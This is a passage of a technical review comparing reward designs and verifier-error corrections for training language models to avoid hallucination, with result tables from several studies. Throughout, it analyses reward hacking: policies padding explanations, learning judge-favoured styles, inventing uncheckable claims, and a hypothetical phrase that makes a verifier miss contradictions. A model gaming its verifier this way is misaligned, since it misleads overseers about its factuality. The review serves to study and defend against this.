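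The researchers took prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI models, and kept those whose answers contained checkable facts. For each prompt, they searched Google using the recorded answer and stored up to ten web pages, discarding prompts with fewer than three. During training, a keyword search selected the eight passages most similar to the policy's response. The verifier, Qwen3-32B, processed the prompt, the response and the passages in a single pass, which made scoring two to four times as fast as with a VeriScore reward, depending on response length.

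They trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B with GRPO, using eight responses per prompt and usually 2,000 steps. The hallucination rate for long answers is the share of claims not found to be supported in a separate evaluation. For short questions, it is the share of wrong answers when the model is allowed to say it does not know. GPT-4.1 judged the answers on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark whose win rate is adjusted for length.

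| Model and reward | Long-form hallucination (%) | Short-form hallucination (%) | AlpacaEval win rate (%) | Average of ten skill tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 61.9 | 60.6 | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, VeriScore | 40.6 | 42.3 | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, binary | 37.5 | 27.6 | 53.9 | 62.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 66.2 | 68.7 | 41.7 | 58.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, VeriScore | 46.9 | 62.2 | 38.4 | 57.5 |
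| Qwen3-4B, binary | 37.7 | 41.9 | 43.0 | 58.2 |

For long answers from the larger model, the two rewards reduced hallucination by similar amounts. The binary reward did better on biographies, with a hallucination rate of 45.8% compared with 51.7%, but the two were almost equal on questions about a wider range of entities, at 29.2% and 29.5%. The binary reward's clearer advantage is that it did not lower the AlpacaEval score.

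That comparison may overstate the binary reward's advantage. The VeriScore run had half as much training, stopping after 1,000 steps because longer training damaged other skills. The paper also doesn't mention a relevance term in its VeriScore reward. Adding one raised the win rate in the original study of that reward, so leaving it out may explain some of the drop on AlpacaEval.

The policy wrote shorter biographies, as the arithmetic predicts, but unexpectedly, nearly all the claims it dropped were unsupported. The average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. This is possible only if the model has some internal signal of which claims are doubtful, because without one it could reduce its errors only by cutting true and false claims alike.

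On short questions, the binary reward is the same for admitting ignorance as for answering correctly. After training, Qwen3-8B declined to answer 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a set of questions about entities that vary in popularity. Its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. By these figures, the share of all questions it answered correctly fell only slightly, from about 20% to 18%. When the researchers told the model to guess anyway, its accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 20.2% before training, so it had not forgotten the answers.

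### Which part of the rule matters

To find out why the binary reward worked, the researchers trained with three alternatives. The first gave a reward of 1 if VeriScore found at least half of the claims supported. The policy remained sensitive to writing style, and its general quality fell. The second rewarded the share of claims that the evidence did not contradict, and the policy added true but less relevant statements. The third used the same verifier's factuality rating from 0 to 10, and the policy learned the styles that the verifier rated highly.

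*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* concludes that the reward must be binary and judge the response as a whole. The ablations only partly support this. A threshold of one half is much more lenient than an all-or-nothing rule. With the error rates used above, a response with ten true and ten false claims would usually pass. None of the alternatives checked each claim separately and required all of them to pass. The ablations therefore don't show whether reading the whole response at once matters, or whether any rule that fails a response for a single contradiction would work as well.

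The strength of the KL penalty was critical. With a coefficient of 0.001, the policy took the shortcut that the arithmetic predicts and wrote brief, uninformative answers. With 0.003, the answers stayed informative and hallucination still fell. This is plausible given the size of the penalty. If the log-probability of a typical response has moved by 100 from its value under the starting model, the penalty is 0.1 at the lower coefficient and 0.3 at the higher one, compared with a reward of 1 for passing.

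The paper also lists 0.001 as the coefficient for the main Qwen3-8B run, which did not collapse into short answers. It does not explain the difference. Developers who adopt this reward should expect to tune the coefficient while tracking the number of correct claims. The researchers' further safeguard was to stop training if any skill benchmark dropped by more than 10%.

### Strict about contradictions, lenient about gaps

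The paper defines a correct response as one that the evidence fully supports, but its reward is more lenient. The verifier is instructed to give full credit to information missing from the passages, as long as nothing contradicts it. The stored pages came from a search based on WildChat's recorded answer, so they are least likely to cover details that the policy adds on its own. Inventing details too obscure to contradict would therefore be an obvious way to exploit this reward.

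The evaluation offers some evidence that the policy did not invent uncheckable claims on a large scale. It counted a claim as a hallucination unless GPT-4.1-mini found support for it, so filling biographies with such inventions would have worsened the score. The evaluation used a different verifier and a stricter rule than the reward, so it was more informative than repeating the training verdicts would have been. But it covered only well-defined entities with documents about them, not the broader prompts used in training.

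*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* also describes the binary reward as robust to noise in retrieval and verification. It argues that small stylistic changes can slightly raise a continuous score but affect a binary reward only if they change the verdict. The paper supports this with benchmark scores and a few example responses. The researchers did not measure how often Qwen3-32B missed contradictions or reported ones that did not exist, so robustness to verdict errors remains an inference.

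A single verdict per response also gives each verifier error a larger effect on the reward. If the reward is the share of supported claims, a phrase that gets one false claim accepted in a 20-claim response adds 0.05. With a binary reward, a phrase that leads the verifier to overlook every contradiction raises the reward from 0 to 1. If such a phrase exists and the policy sometimes writes it, the binary reward reinforces it more strongly than the share-based reward does.

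### A later comparison with smaller gains

*Only Say What You Know* trained five models with both rewards and tested them on five long-form benchmarks. GPT-5 ran the VeriScore evaluation. Recall measures how close the number of supported claims comes to each benchmark's target.

| Model | Precision: untrained | VeriScore | Binary | Recall: untrained | VeriScore | Binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
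| Qwen3-4B | 55.1 | 55.5 | 54.9 | 75.0 | 73.4 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.2 | 60.3 | 62.7 | 79.4 | 78.0 | 76.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.7 | 64.9 | 63.8 | 79.9 | 81.1 | 80.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 56.4 | 54.4 | 54.6 | 63.2 | 73.5 | 74.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.9 | 63.0 | 62.6 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 81.0 |

The original study's large improvement hardly appears here. Qwen3-8B gained 2.4 points of precision under the binary reward. On biographies, precision fell slightly, from 30.7% to 29.6%, whereas in the original study it rose from 23.8% to 54.2%. Both Llama models gained a lot of recall under the binary reward, although the expected pressure towards short answers would have lowered it.

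The paper does not report the KL coefficient, number of steps or verifier for these runs, and the original study found that the result depends heavily on the KL coefficient. The baselines may have had too little training or too strong a KL penalty. The two papers also had different interests in the result, because the original study proposed the binary reward and this one tested it as a competitor to a new method. It is therefore best to treat the original gains as achievable under one set-up rather than typical of the binary reward.

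The new method applies a conservative threshold to training text rather than to a reward. VeriScore checks each step of a model's reasoning, and a step counts as reliable if the share of its claims that are supported reaches the threshold. GPT-5 then rewrites the answer so that it depends only on reliable steps, and the model learns from the rewritten examples. This raised Qwen3-8B's precision to 70.8 and lowered its recall to 73.1.

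Thresholds of 0.4 to 0.5 gave the best overall scores among values from 0.2 to 0.6, because stricter ones removed too much useful information. By the formula above, a threshold of 0.5 corresponds to valuing a truth and a falsehood equally, which suits a score that balances precision and recall. Developers who care more about avoiding falsehoods would choose a higher threshold. Because the policy learns from fixed examples, it cannot discover and reinforce new verifier errors during this stage. However, VeriScore supplied both the labels and the evaluation, so any errors common to both would count as improvements.

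### Whether false supports cost more than false refutes

A conservative rule makes most sense if false supports do more damage than false refutes. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), a study of how to find faults in verifiers before training, argues that they do, since false supports are more directly connected to reward hacking. Arunkumar and colleagues tried to measure the difference in a setting where a program can compute the true reward exactly.

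The task was to explain decisions made by an access policy, a list of rules that allows or blocks an AI agent's actions. Each decision depends on ten features, such as the user's role and the type of data involved. There are 124,416 possible combinations, few enough for a program to find every smallest set of features that is enough to determine a decision. Qwen3-4B wrote a short explanation of each decision. Each explanation's true score combined the precision and recall of the features it cited, with penalties for excess length or naming the wrong decision.

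Arunkumar and colleagues then trained the model for 150 steps against faulty versions of this verifier, while the exact one scored every output in the background. Before training, they measured each faulty verifier's selection error, the probability that it scores the worse of two explanations higher. They also measured its bias, the average difference between its score and the true one, and called a verifier optimistic if its bias was positive and pessimistic if it was negative. The model's true score on unseen policies was 0.731 before training. Two values in the last column come from two runs.

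| Verifier used in training | Selection error | Bias | True score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Ignores superfluous features | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Rewards recall only | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 |
| Misreads 5% of features at random | 0.080 | −0.027 | 0.821 |
| Misreads 15% of features at random | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Misreads 30% of features at random | 0.351 | −0.117 | 0.641 |
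| Language-model judge | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 |

The policy exploited both optimistic verifiers in the table by padding its explanations. With the verifier that ignored superfluous features, a typical explanation from late in training cited eight features when only three determined the result. That verifier's score on unseen policies reached 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667. The language-model judge was slightly pessimistic but ranked explanations well, and training against it did no measurable harm.

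To compare the two kinds of verifier, Arunkumar and colleagues defined damage as the true score lost relative to training with the exact verifier. They modelled it as

damage ≈ β × selection error × share of steps that produced an update.

The coefficient β was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones, a ratio of 2.3 (95% interval 1.7 to 7.3). The paper recommends a pessimistic verifier when developers have to choose between the two.

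The ratio depends on the last term of the formula. Optimistic verifiers often gave every output in a group the same top score, so those steps produced no update. A fit to the published figures without that term gives about 0.60 for optimistic verifiers and 0.76 for pessimistic ones, which reverses the order. The reversal comes from a verifier that checked only whether the explanation named the right decision. It produced updates in 13 of 150 steps, so it did little damage relative to its large selection error. Without that run, the optimistic figure is about 1.0. In absolute terms, misreading 15% of features did as much damage as the padding exploits.

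The results also do not isolate the effect of false refutes, because no verifier in the study erred only by rejecting good explanations. Random misreading both adds features to an explanation and removes them, so it causes false supports as well as false refutes. The optimistic verifiers had a blind spot that the policy could exploit by citing more features. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that exploitable errors are dangerous than that false supports are.

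A second implementation, with other models and settings, reproduced the direction of the padding result but not its size. Ignoring superfluous features caused a loss in all ten runs, clearly in seven, but the loss ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with about 0.22 in the first implementation. The optimistic coefficient was again larger, by a factor of 3.2 (interval 1.0 to 10.5).

In the original runs, the two kinds of error did differ in how easy they were to notice. When the policy exploited an optimistic verifier, the training reward looked nearly perfect, so developers might miss the problem. When the verifier misread features at random, the score it gave fell further below the exact verifier's as the noise increased, which developers would notice.

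### Why studies of random errors disagree

In other experiments, false refutes did more harm than false supports. According to Arunkumar and colleagues, Mitsuhashi and colleagues found this when they injected random errors of both kinds into training on school mathematics problems. In the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, random false refutes also did more harm to OLMo3, but false supports did slightly more harm to Qwen3. False supports also did slightly more harm to the code model that Rad and colleagues trained.

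The policy's accuracy may explain part of the disagreement. In the model by Rad and colleagues, learning speed is proportional to J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If one verifier rejects a random half of correct answers and another accepts a random half of wrong ones, J is 0.5 for both, but σ differs.

| Share of answers that are correct | J/σ with false refutes | J/σ with false supports |
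|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.67 | 1.02 |
| 50% | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| 90% | 1.01 | 2.29 |

False supports do more to slow learning when the policy is usually wrong, because the verifier has many wrong answers to accept, and false refutes do more once the policy is usually right. This fits the code experiment, in which accuracy stayed near 20%, and the result for OLMo3, whose accuracy reached 80% or more. It does not fit the result for Qwen3, which was also accurate by the end, so other factors must matter too.

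The effect of noise also depends on whether it applies to the whole response or to each part of it. Arunkumar and colleagues cite a finding that up to 15% random noise is tolerable when the verifier judges only the final outcome. In their own task, misreading each of ten features 15% of the time corrupts about 80% of explanations, and performance fell much more. With the same noise, the true score fell even further, to 0.083, under their first training recipe, which did not limit the size of the gradients. A verifier that judges a response claim by claim has the same problem, because a small error rate per claim affects most long responses.

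The most common type of error also differs between fields. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) reports that rule-based checkers in mathematics often reject correct answers in an unexpected format, and it tested using a small language model to recheck rejected answers. Test suites for code tend to accept wrong solutions instead. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* cites an audit of two benchmarks in which the tests for 25% to 28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution.

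When verifier errors are random, neither false supports nor false refutes are always worse. When the policy can learn to trigger the errors, false supports are worse because training reinforces them, whereas the policy can often avoid a systematic false refute. If it avoids one by leaving out true claims, precision does not measure that loss.

A stricter rule therefore helps most when it blocks a specific exploit. It helps less with a verifier like VeriScore, which, if the audit is right, already rejects far more true claims than it accepts false ones. Reducing the number of false supports alone is also not enough. The arithmetic checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer trained worse policies despite making fewer errors at the start, probably because those errors all pushed the model's answers in the same direction.

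## Weighting verdicts by their uncertainty

A threshold gives a verdict just past the cutoff the same weight as a near-certain one. Developers can instead give more weight to verdicts that are more likely to be right. The most direct way is to use the verifier's probability that a claim is true as the reward. This assumes that the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 90% of claims rated at 90% are true, and that they stay calibrated on text that training has pushed towards high ratings.

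Developers can also measure the verifier's error rates and correct every reward for them, which assumes that the rates do not change or depend on the policy's wording. Another option is to send low-confidence verdicts to a stronger checker, which assumes that the first verifier has low confidence when it is wrong and that the second checker does not make the same errors. When several verifiers are combined, a penalty for disagreement also lowers the reward for uncertain claims.

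### The verifier's confidence as a reward

Suppose a calibrated verifier rates 40 of 100 claims at 95%, 20 at 50% and 40 at 5%, so 50 are true. If it accepts every claim it rates at 50% or more, it accepts 96% of the true claims and 24% of the false ones, a difference (J) of 0.72. If the rating itself is used as a graded reward, true claims earn 0.82 on average and false ones 0.18. This difference of 0.65 is smaller than J, but the graded reward also varies less by chance. The difference is 2.7 standard deviations with the graded reward and 2.2 with the yes-or-no verdict, so the graded reward gives a cleaner signal.

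Training harms the verifier's calibration when the policy learns a feature that raises the rating without making the claim more likely to be true. If training only made highly rated claims more common, 95% of the claims rated at 95% would still be true. Suppose the verifier rates 1,000 claims at 90%, and 900 of them are true. Fifty of the 1,000 cite unnamed official records, and only 10 of those are true. The rating is still right on average because 890 of the other 950 are true. If training spreads the citation to half of all claims with this rating, only about 57% of the claims rated at 90% will be true.

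The original GRPO amplifies small differences in the verifier's confidence. If four answers state the same facts and the verifier rates them between 0.94 and 0.96, dividing by the standard deviation turns those differences into advantages as large as those that separate true answers from false ones. Chen and colleagues used a variant without this division, which avoids the problem.

In the experiments by Rentschler and Roberts and in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, policies trained on graded scores learned the wording or style that the judge scored highly. Neither result shows how long a well-calibrated score would have stayed well calibrated during training.

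Gupta and Joshi report a better outcome in mathematics for a method that trains the policy on its own most common answer. Weighting the votes with a verifier beat plain majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, although only 25% to 39% of the answers the verifier accepted were correct. Using the same verifier to discard answers made results worse. They also describe RLPR, which rewards the policy's own average probability for the words of a reference answer. This score separated right from wrong answers better than a verifier model did (area under the ROC curve of about 0.90 compared with 0.69, where 0.5 is chance). RLPR needs a reference answer, which long factual answers usually lack.

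### Correcting rewards for known error rates

Let V be 1 if the verifier accepts a claim and 0 if it rejects it. With a false-support rate of s and a false-refute rate of r, V averages 1 − r for true claims and s for false ones. The difference is J, so subtracting s and dividing by J puts the averages at 1 and 0:

corrected reward = (V − s)/J.

This is the backward correction, which researchers adapted from methods for learning with noisy labels. If the verifier accepts 10% of false claims and rejects 20% of true ones, J is 0.7. The reward is then 0.9/0.7, or 1.29, for an accepted claim and −0.1/0.7, or −0.14, for a rejected one. The average reward is 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1 for true claims and 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 = 0 for false claims.

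Suppose the policy starts making a kind of false claim that the verifier accepts 90% of the time. The average corrected reward for these claims is (0.9 − 0.1)/0.7, or 1.14, slightly more than the average of 1 for true claims. The false claims also had the higher average before correction, at 0.90 compared with 0.80. A correction with fixed rates cannot reverse this order, because it gives every accepted claim the same reward and every rejected claim the same lower reward.

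The verifier's error rates can also go out of date even if the model being trained doesn't exploit the verifier. Gupta and Joshi cite a test, done outside reinforcement learning, in which a verifier without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% from stronger ones. If developers kept using the 68% figure to correct rewards after the actual rate had fallen to 17%, and the verifier rejected 10% of correct answers throughout, the average corrected reward for a wrong answer would rise from 0 to 0.88, compared with 1 for a correct answer.

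In the original GRPO, the correction changes nothing even when its assumptions hold, because subtracting the group average removes s and dividing by the standard deviation removes J. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides by an estimate of the standard deviation a perfect verifier would have given. In the variant that doesn't divide by a standard deviation, the correction multiplies every advantage by 1/J, or 1.43 in the example. That strengthens the reward relative to the KL penalty. Otherwise, random errors leave the policy closer to its starting point. Multiplying the penalty's coefficient by J instead would restore the same balance.

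When the reward in factuality training is the number of supported claims, random verifier errors create an incentive to pad responses with false claims. The correction also removes this incentive, because an additional false claim then adds nothing to the reward on average.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* also derives a forward correction, which needs only the false-refute rate, r. It multiplies the update for an accepted answer by r and the update for a rejected answer by r − 1. With the rates above, these weights are 0.2 and −0.8. The average weight is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0 for correct answers and 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7 for wrong ones. Training lowers the probability of wrong answers, and correct answers gain what the wrong ones lose. The exploit has an average weight of +0.1, so this correction favours it too.

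### Forward and backward corrections in mathematics

The paper tested both corrections on competition mathematics, using models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. With verdicts flipped at random to produce 10% false supports and 20% false refutes, both corrections beat uncorrected training and performed nearly as well as training with clean rewards.

In a harder test, the false-refute rate depended on the answer's format: 5% for standard formats and 45% for unusual ones. The false-support rate was fixed at 20%. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 20.3% on six benchmarks before training, 17.6% after uncorrected training, 31.2% with the backward correction and 31.9% with the forward one. The corrections thus worked despite one kind of systematic error. But the policy had no exploit to learn in this test, because it could avoid false refutes by changing its format but no feature of the text made false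 supports more likely. According to the paper, when errors depend on wording, a bias remains that neither correction removes.

For natural errors, the researchers used a rule-based checker that compares the final answer with a key. To estimate r, they sent a random sample of rejections, about 10% according to Gupta and Joshi, to TinyV, the small model that rechecks rejected answers. Suppose the checker accepts 400 of 1,000 answers and rejects 600, and TinyV overturns 6 of 60 sampled rejections. That implies about 60 of the 600 rejections were wrong, so r is about 60/460, or 13%. The estimate assumes that the rule-based checker never accepts a wrong answer and that TinyV overturns only wrong rejections.

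The table shows average accuracy on the six benchmarks. "Appeals" means that the small model's reversals also changed the rewards, without any correction to the update.

| Model | Untrained | Rule-based checker | Small model as judge | Appeals | Appeals and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
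| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The forward correction beat the plain rule-based checker by 1.4 to 2.4 points, but it is unclear whether knowing the error rate produced the gain. The forward weight is V − (1 − r), the verdict minus a constant, and in theory subtracting any constant leaves the average direction of the update unchanged. The practical difference is that the forward correction, unlike GRPO, does not compare answers within a group. If the checker rejects every answer to a question, under GRPO the model learns nothing from them, whereas the forward correction makes all of them less likely. In tests with injected noise, accuracy hardly changed when the experimenters supplied values of r between 0.1 and 0.3 instead of the true 0.2. The paper presents this as robustness, but it would also happen if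 the estimate mattered little. Training with an arbitrary constant in place of 1 − r would show whether the estimate matters.

### Estimated error rates for reward models

El Mansouri and colleagues applied the backward correction to off-the-shelf reward models. They set aside 20% of the training problems, altered half of the correct answers to make them wrong, and counted the reward model's mistakes. The next table shows results with the variant of GRPO that omits the division. The first four rows cover GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and the last two cover APPS, a set of programming problems.

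| Policy | Reward model | s (%) | r (%) | Accuracy, uncorrected (%) | Accuracy, corrected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 21.6 | 32.4 | 72.6 | 74.9 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | AceMath-7B-RM | 2.0 | 39.2 | 70.9 | 73.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 21.6 | 32.4 | 64.0 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AceMath-7B-RM | 2.0 | 39.2 | 52.5 | 59.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | RM-Mistral-7B | 53.0 | 23.3 | 9.0 | 10.5 |
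| Llama-3.2-1B | RM-Mistral-7B | 53.0 | 23.3 | 8.6 | 8.7 |

All six comparisons favour the correction, but some of the differences may be chance. One of the paper's controls indicates how much results vary between runs. With the original GRPO, applying the backward correction without adjusting the standard deviation should give the same results as uncorrected training, because the correction cancels. Accuracy was instead 3.7 points lower with one reward model and 0.8 points higher with the other. El Mansouri and colleagues take the drop as evidence that both parts of their method are necessary, but given their algebra, it is more likely noise. In the same comparison, the full method gained 2.7 and 2.8 points over uncorrected GRPO, less than the size of that drop.

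The false-support rates may also be too low. An answer with an altered number is probably easier to reject than a plausible mistake by the policy, and the policy's own mistakes are the ones that matter in training. Developers of a claim verifier could avoid this problem by labelling claims that the policy wrote.

According to El Mansouri and colleagues' formula, labeling 8.8/(δJ)² true examples and the same number of false ones is enough to estimate J to within a relative error of δ with 95% confidence. For a J of 0.7 and an error of 10%, that is about 1,800 of each. If each answer has 20 claims, half of them true, developers would have to check about 180 answers. At $4 per answer, an estimate that Chen and colleagues cite, one measurement would cost about $720. Claims in the same answer often depend on the same evidence, so their errors are not independent and developers would need more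 labels than the formula gives. They would also have to repeat the measurement as the policy changes.

### Wrong labels that follow the model's own mistakes

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested the forward correction on a more difficult type of error. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with its own wrong answers as the answer key, after removing the 16.4% of an earlier dataset that failed their check that the labels were wrong. Half of the labels were wrong, and they gave the correction the true noise rates. The correction and four other modified algorithms all finished 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO with clean labels, and none beat GRPO on the noisy labels by more than 2 points on every benchmark.

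The value of J explains the failure. On a question with a wrong key, the checker rejects every correct answer, so r is 1 and J is −s, where s is the share of wrong answers that match the key. Since the key is a mistake the model already tends to make, s can be large, and training moves the policy further towards that mistake. J may still be positive when averaged over all questions, but a correction based on the average treats every question alike, so it cannot change the direction of training on the questions where J is negative.

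Human mistakes had a similar effect. Zhu and Kang took 600 questions from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and found errors in 372 of them. Models trained with GRPO on the original data were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate than models trained on the corrected data. When the forward correction was used on the original data, the gap was 5.1 to 16.3 points, and one large model did significantly worse than with plain GRPO.

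These errors were in the answer key, which the checkers applied correctly. The closest equivalent in claim verification is a misleading page at the top of the search results. The verifier then accepts the page's false version of a fact and refutes the true one in every answer of the group. If the falsehood is common on the web, the policy has probably learned it already. A better source could correct for this, but no single pair of error rates can.

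### Referring cases to another checker

Referral replaces some of the first verifier's verdicts instead of rescaling them. Before building TinyV, a system of this type, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 226,000 answers that a rule-based mathematics checker had rejected. Two larger language models agreed that 38.5% of these answers were correct, and a manual check of 200 such cases found one mistake.

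Most of TinyV's average accuracy gain came from HardVerify-Math, a benchmark Xu and colleagues built from questions whose answers are hard to verify. Accuracy there rose by 10.0 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 6.4 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On the other three benchmarks, the average gains were 0.2 and 1.6 points, respectively.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, appeals to the same small model did not help on their own, and three of four models did worse than with the rule-based checker. The choice of questions may explain the difference. Xu and colleagues selected questions on which the rule-based checker had wrongly rejected answers, while the other study used DeepScaleR, a set that Xu and colleagues describe as easy to verify. Suppose the small model accepts 90% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. If 38.5% of the checker's rejections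 are mistakes, 8% of the small model's reversals are wrong, but if only 5% are mistakes, more than half of the reversals are wrong and appeals do more harm than good.

By this reasoning, referral may suit claim verification. In the audit by Amatya and colleagues, about 35% of the claims VeriScore rejected were true, close to the figure for the mathematics checker. But a system that refers only rejected claims can't correct the false claims the verifier accepted, and it may wrongly accept more.

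The next table compares ways of choosing which claims to refer to a second checker. Half of all claims are true. The first verifier has the error rates that the audit suggested for VeriScore, 4% false supports and 27% false refutes. The second checker accepts 2% of false claims and rejects 5% of true ones, and its errors are independent of the first verifier's. The last column shows the average reward for a false claim containing a phrase that always makes the first verifier accept it but has no effect on the second checker.

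| Claims referred | Share of all claims | False support | False refute | J | False claim with the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 4.0% | 27.0% | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| All rejections | 61.5% | 5.9% | 1.4% | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| All acceptances | 38.5% | 0.1% | 30.7% | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| A random 30% of acceptances | 11.6% | 2.8% | 28.1% | 0.69 | 0.71 |

Referring rejections to the second checker greatly improves J but doesn't lower the reward for the phrase, because claims that contain it never reach that checker. Referring acceptances makes the phrase almost worthless, though it hardly changes J. Referring even a random 30% of acceptances lowers the phrase's average reward to 0.71, just below the 0.72 that a true claim earns. Developers who looked only at J would choose to refer rejections.

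Referring only uncertain claims for a second check also misses this exploit if the phrase makes the verifier confident, which is the same weakness as in EAVer's confidence rule. The policy cannot use wording to avoid a random sample, but the sample includes many claims that don't need a second check. Referring a mix of uncertain claims and randomly chosen acceptances would cover both ordinary mistakes and confident ones.

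The extra compute per claim is the share of claims referred multiplied by the compute each second check uses. Gupta and Joshi describe another system that applies rules first and then a model. It improved accuracy by 2.3 points and lengthened training by 25.7%, compared with 6% for TinyV. In the training run by Chen and colleagues, verification occupied 32 processors. If the second checker used as much compute per claim as the first, referring all rejections in the example would take about 20 more processors, and referring 30% of acceptances would take about 4. If it used ten times as much, referring that 30% would take about 37. If an exploit spreads, the first verifier accepts more claims, so the second checker receives more. Once the first verifier accepts everything, the second receives 30% of all claims instead of 11.6%.

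### Weighted penalties in a medical model

*Baichuan-M3* (Baichuan-M3 Team, 2026) used a different kind of weight in factuality training for the medical language model of the same name. The reward combines a task score between 0 and 1, which a language model calculates from a rubric, with a penalty for unsupported claims. An 8-billion-parameter model splits each answer into claims, and a search agent checks each claim against medical sources and labels it "supported", "refuted" or "uncertain".

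The system groups claims with similar meanings and keeps one from each group, so repeating a safe statement does not dilute the penalty. It then weights each remaining claim by its similarity to the closest sentence in the answer. The penalty is the weighted share of claims that are refuted or uncertain. The weighting is meant to punish errors in the central diagnosis more than errors in marginal details. However, a claim from a marginal sentence can match that sentence as closely as a central claim matches its own, so the weight may be a poor measure of importance. A false detail in a long sentence about other matters might even receive a low weight.

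The weights do not depend on how likely a verdict is to be wrong, so none of this is uncertainty weighting. A claim the agent could not settle counts as much as one it refuted, which is the strict rule for missing evidence. The system could weight by uncertainty by giving unsettled claims a smaller penalty, based on how often such claims turn out to be false.

The total reward is the task score minus λ times the penalty, where λ depends on the task score:

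λ = 1/(1 + exp(−50 × (task score − 0.85))).

Below a task score of 0.75, λ is close to 0, so the model can learn to give good answers before the penalty takes effect. Above 0.95, λ is close to 1. The table shows the total reward when 5% or 20% of the weighted claims fail.

| Task score | λ | Total reward, 5% fail | Total reward, 20% fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
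| 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.80 |

When 5% of the weighted claims fail, a better task score always increases the total. When 20% fail, raising the task score from 0.80 to 0.90 lowers the total, which doesn't exceed its value at 0.80 until the task score reaches about 0.98. A better task score can lower the total whenever more than 8% of the weighted claims fail. A policy that cannot easily reduce its unsupported claims may therefore get a higher total by keeping its task score near 0.80, where the penalty hardly applies.

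The system also saves verdicts and reuses them for claims with the same or similar wording. Over training, the share of claims it could answer from saved verdicts rose from below 40% to about 80%, and external searches fell by about 85%. But the system can treat two claims that differ only in a drug's dosage as the same, so one correct verdict can lead it to accept a dangerous variant. *Baichuan-M3* relies on the grouping and weighting of claims to limit such errors, but both also depend on similarity of meaning, so they may miss the same small differences. A confidence score for each match would help, since the system could search again whenever two claims contained different numbers.

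## Updating the verifier during training

All the remedies described so far keep the verifier fixed while the policy changes, so the verifier may end up judging text unlike anything its developers tested it on. Retraining the verifier during training can restore its accuracy, but only if the new labels are more reliable than its own verdicts. The main methods differ most in where they get those labels.

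### How a fixed verifier falls behind

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models solve problems and then judge one another's solutions without seeing the correct answers. The drop that Gupta and Joshi cite comes from mathematics problems, on which Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. The false-support rate therefore rose from 32% to 83%, which leaves a signal strength (J) of at most 0.17 on the stronger model's solutions.

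The stronger models made mistakes that were harder to detect. Weak models often contradicted themselves, whereas strong ones tended to make one early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it. Using a more capable verifier helped only partly. GPT-4o filtered out wrong solutions better than Qwen2.5-7B, but its advantage shrank as the solvers improved, because both verifiers missed more of the errors.

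Zhou and colleagues compared different models and did no reinforcement learning. Training rarely changes a policy as much as replacing an 8-billion-parameter model with a newer one four times its size. Qwen3-32B had never trained against the verifier, so exploitation does not explain the drop in accuracy. The two Qwen models may share some mistakes, although the pattern held for nearly all the verifiers. A claim verifier may lose less accuracy because it can check claims against documents. A wrong birth year, for example, contradicts a reliable source however well the policy writes. The claim verifier's accuracy could still fall if the policy started writing more about subjects that the evidence corpus covers badly.

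There is some evidence of the same problem during training, but it comes from process reward models, which score the individual steps of a solution, rather than from claim verifiers. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a process reward model lost accuracy as reinforcement learning went on. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) trained such a model on 10,000 attempts at a task and then trained an agent against it. The process reward kept rising on validation data, while the agent's success rate peaked and then fell.

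### Three procedures and their labels

A periodic refresh retrains the verifier on what the policy has recently written:

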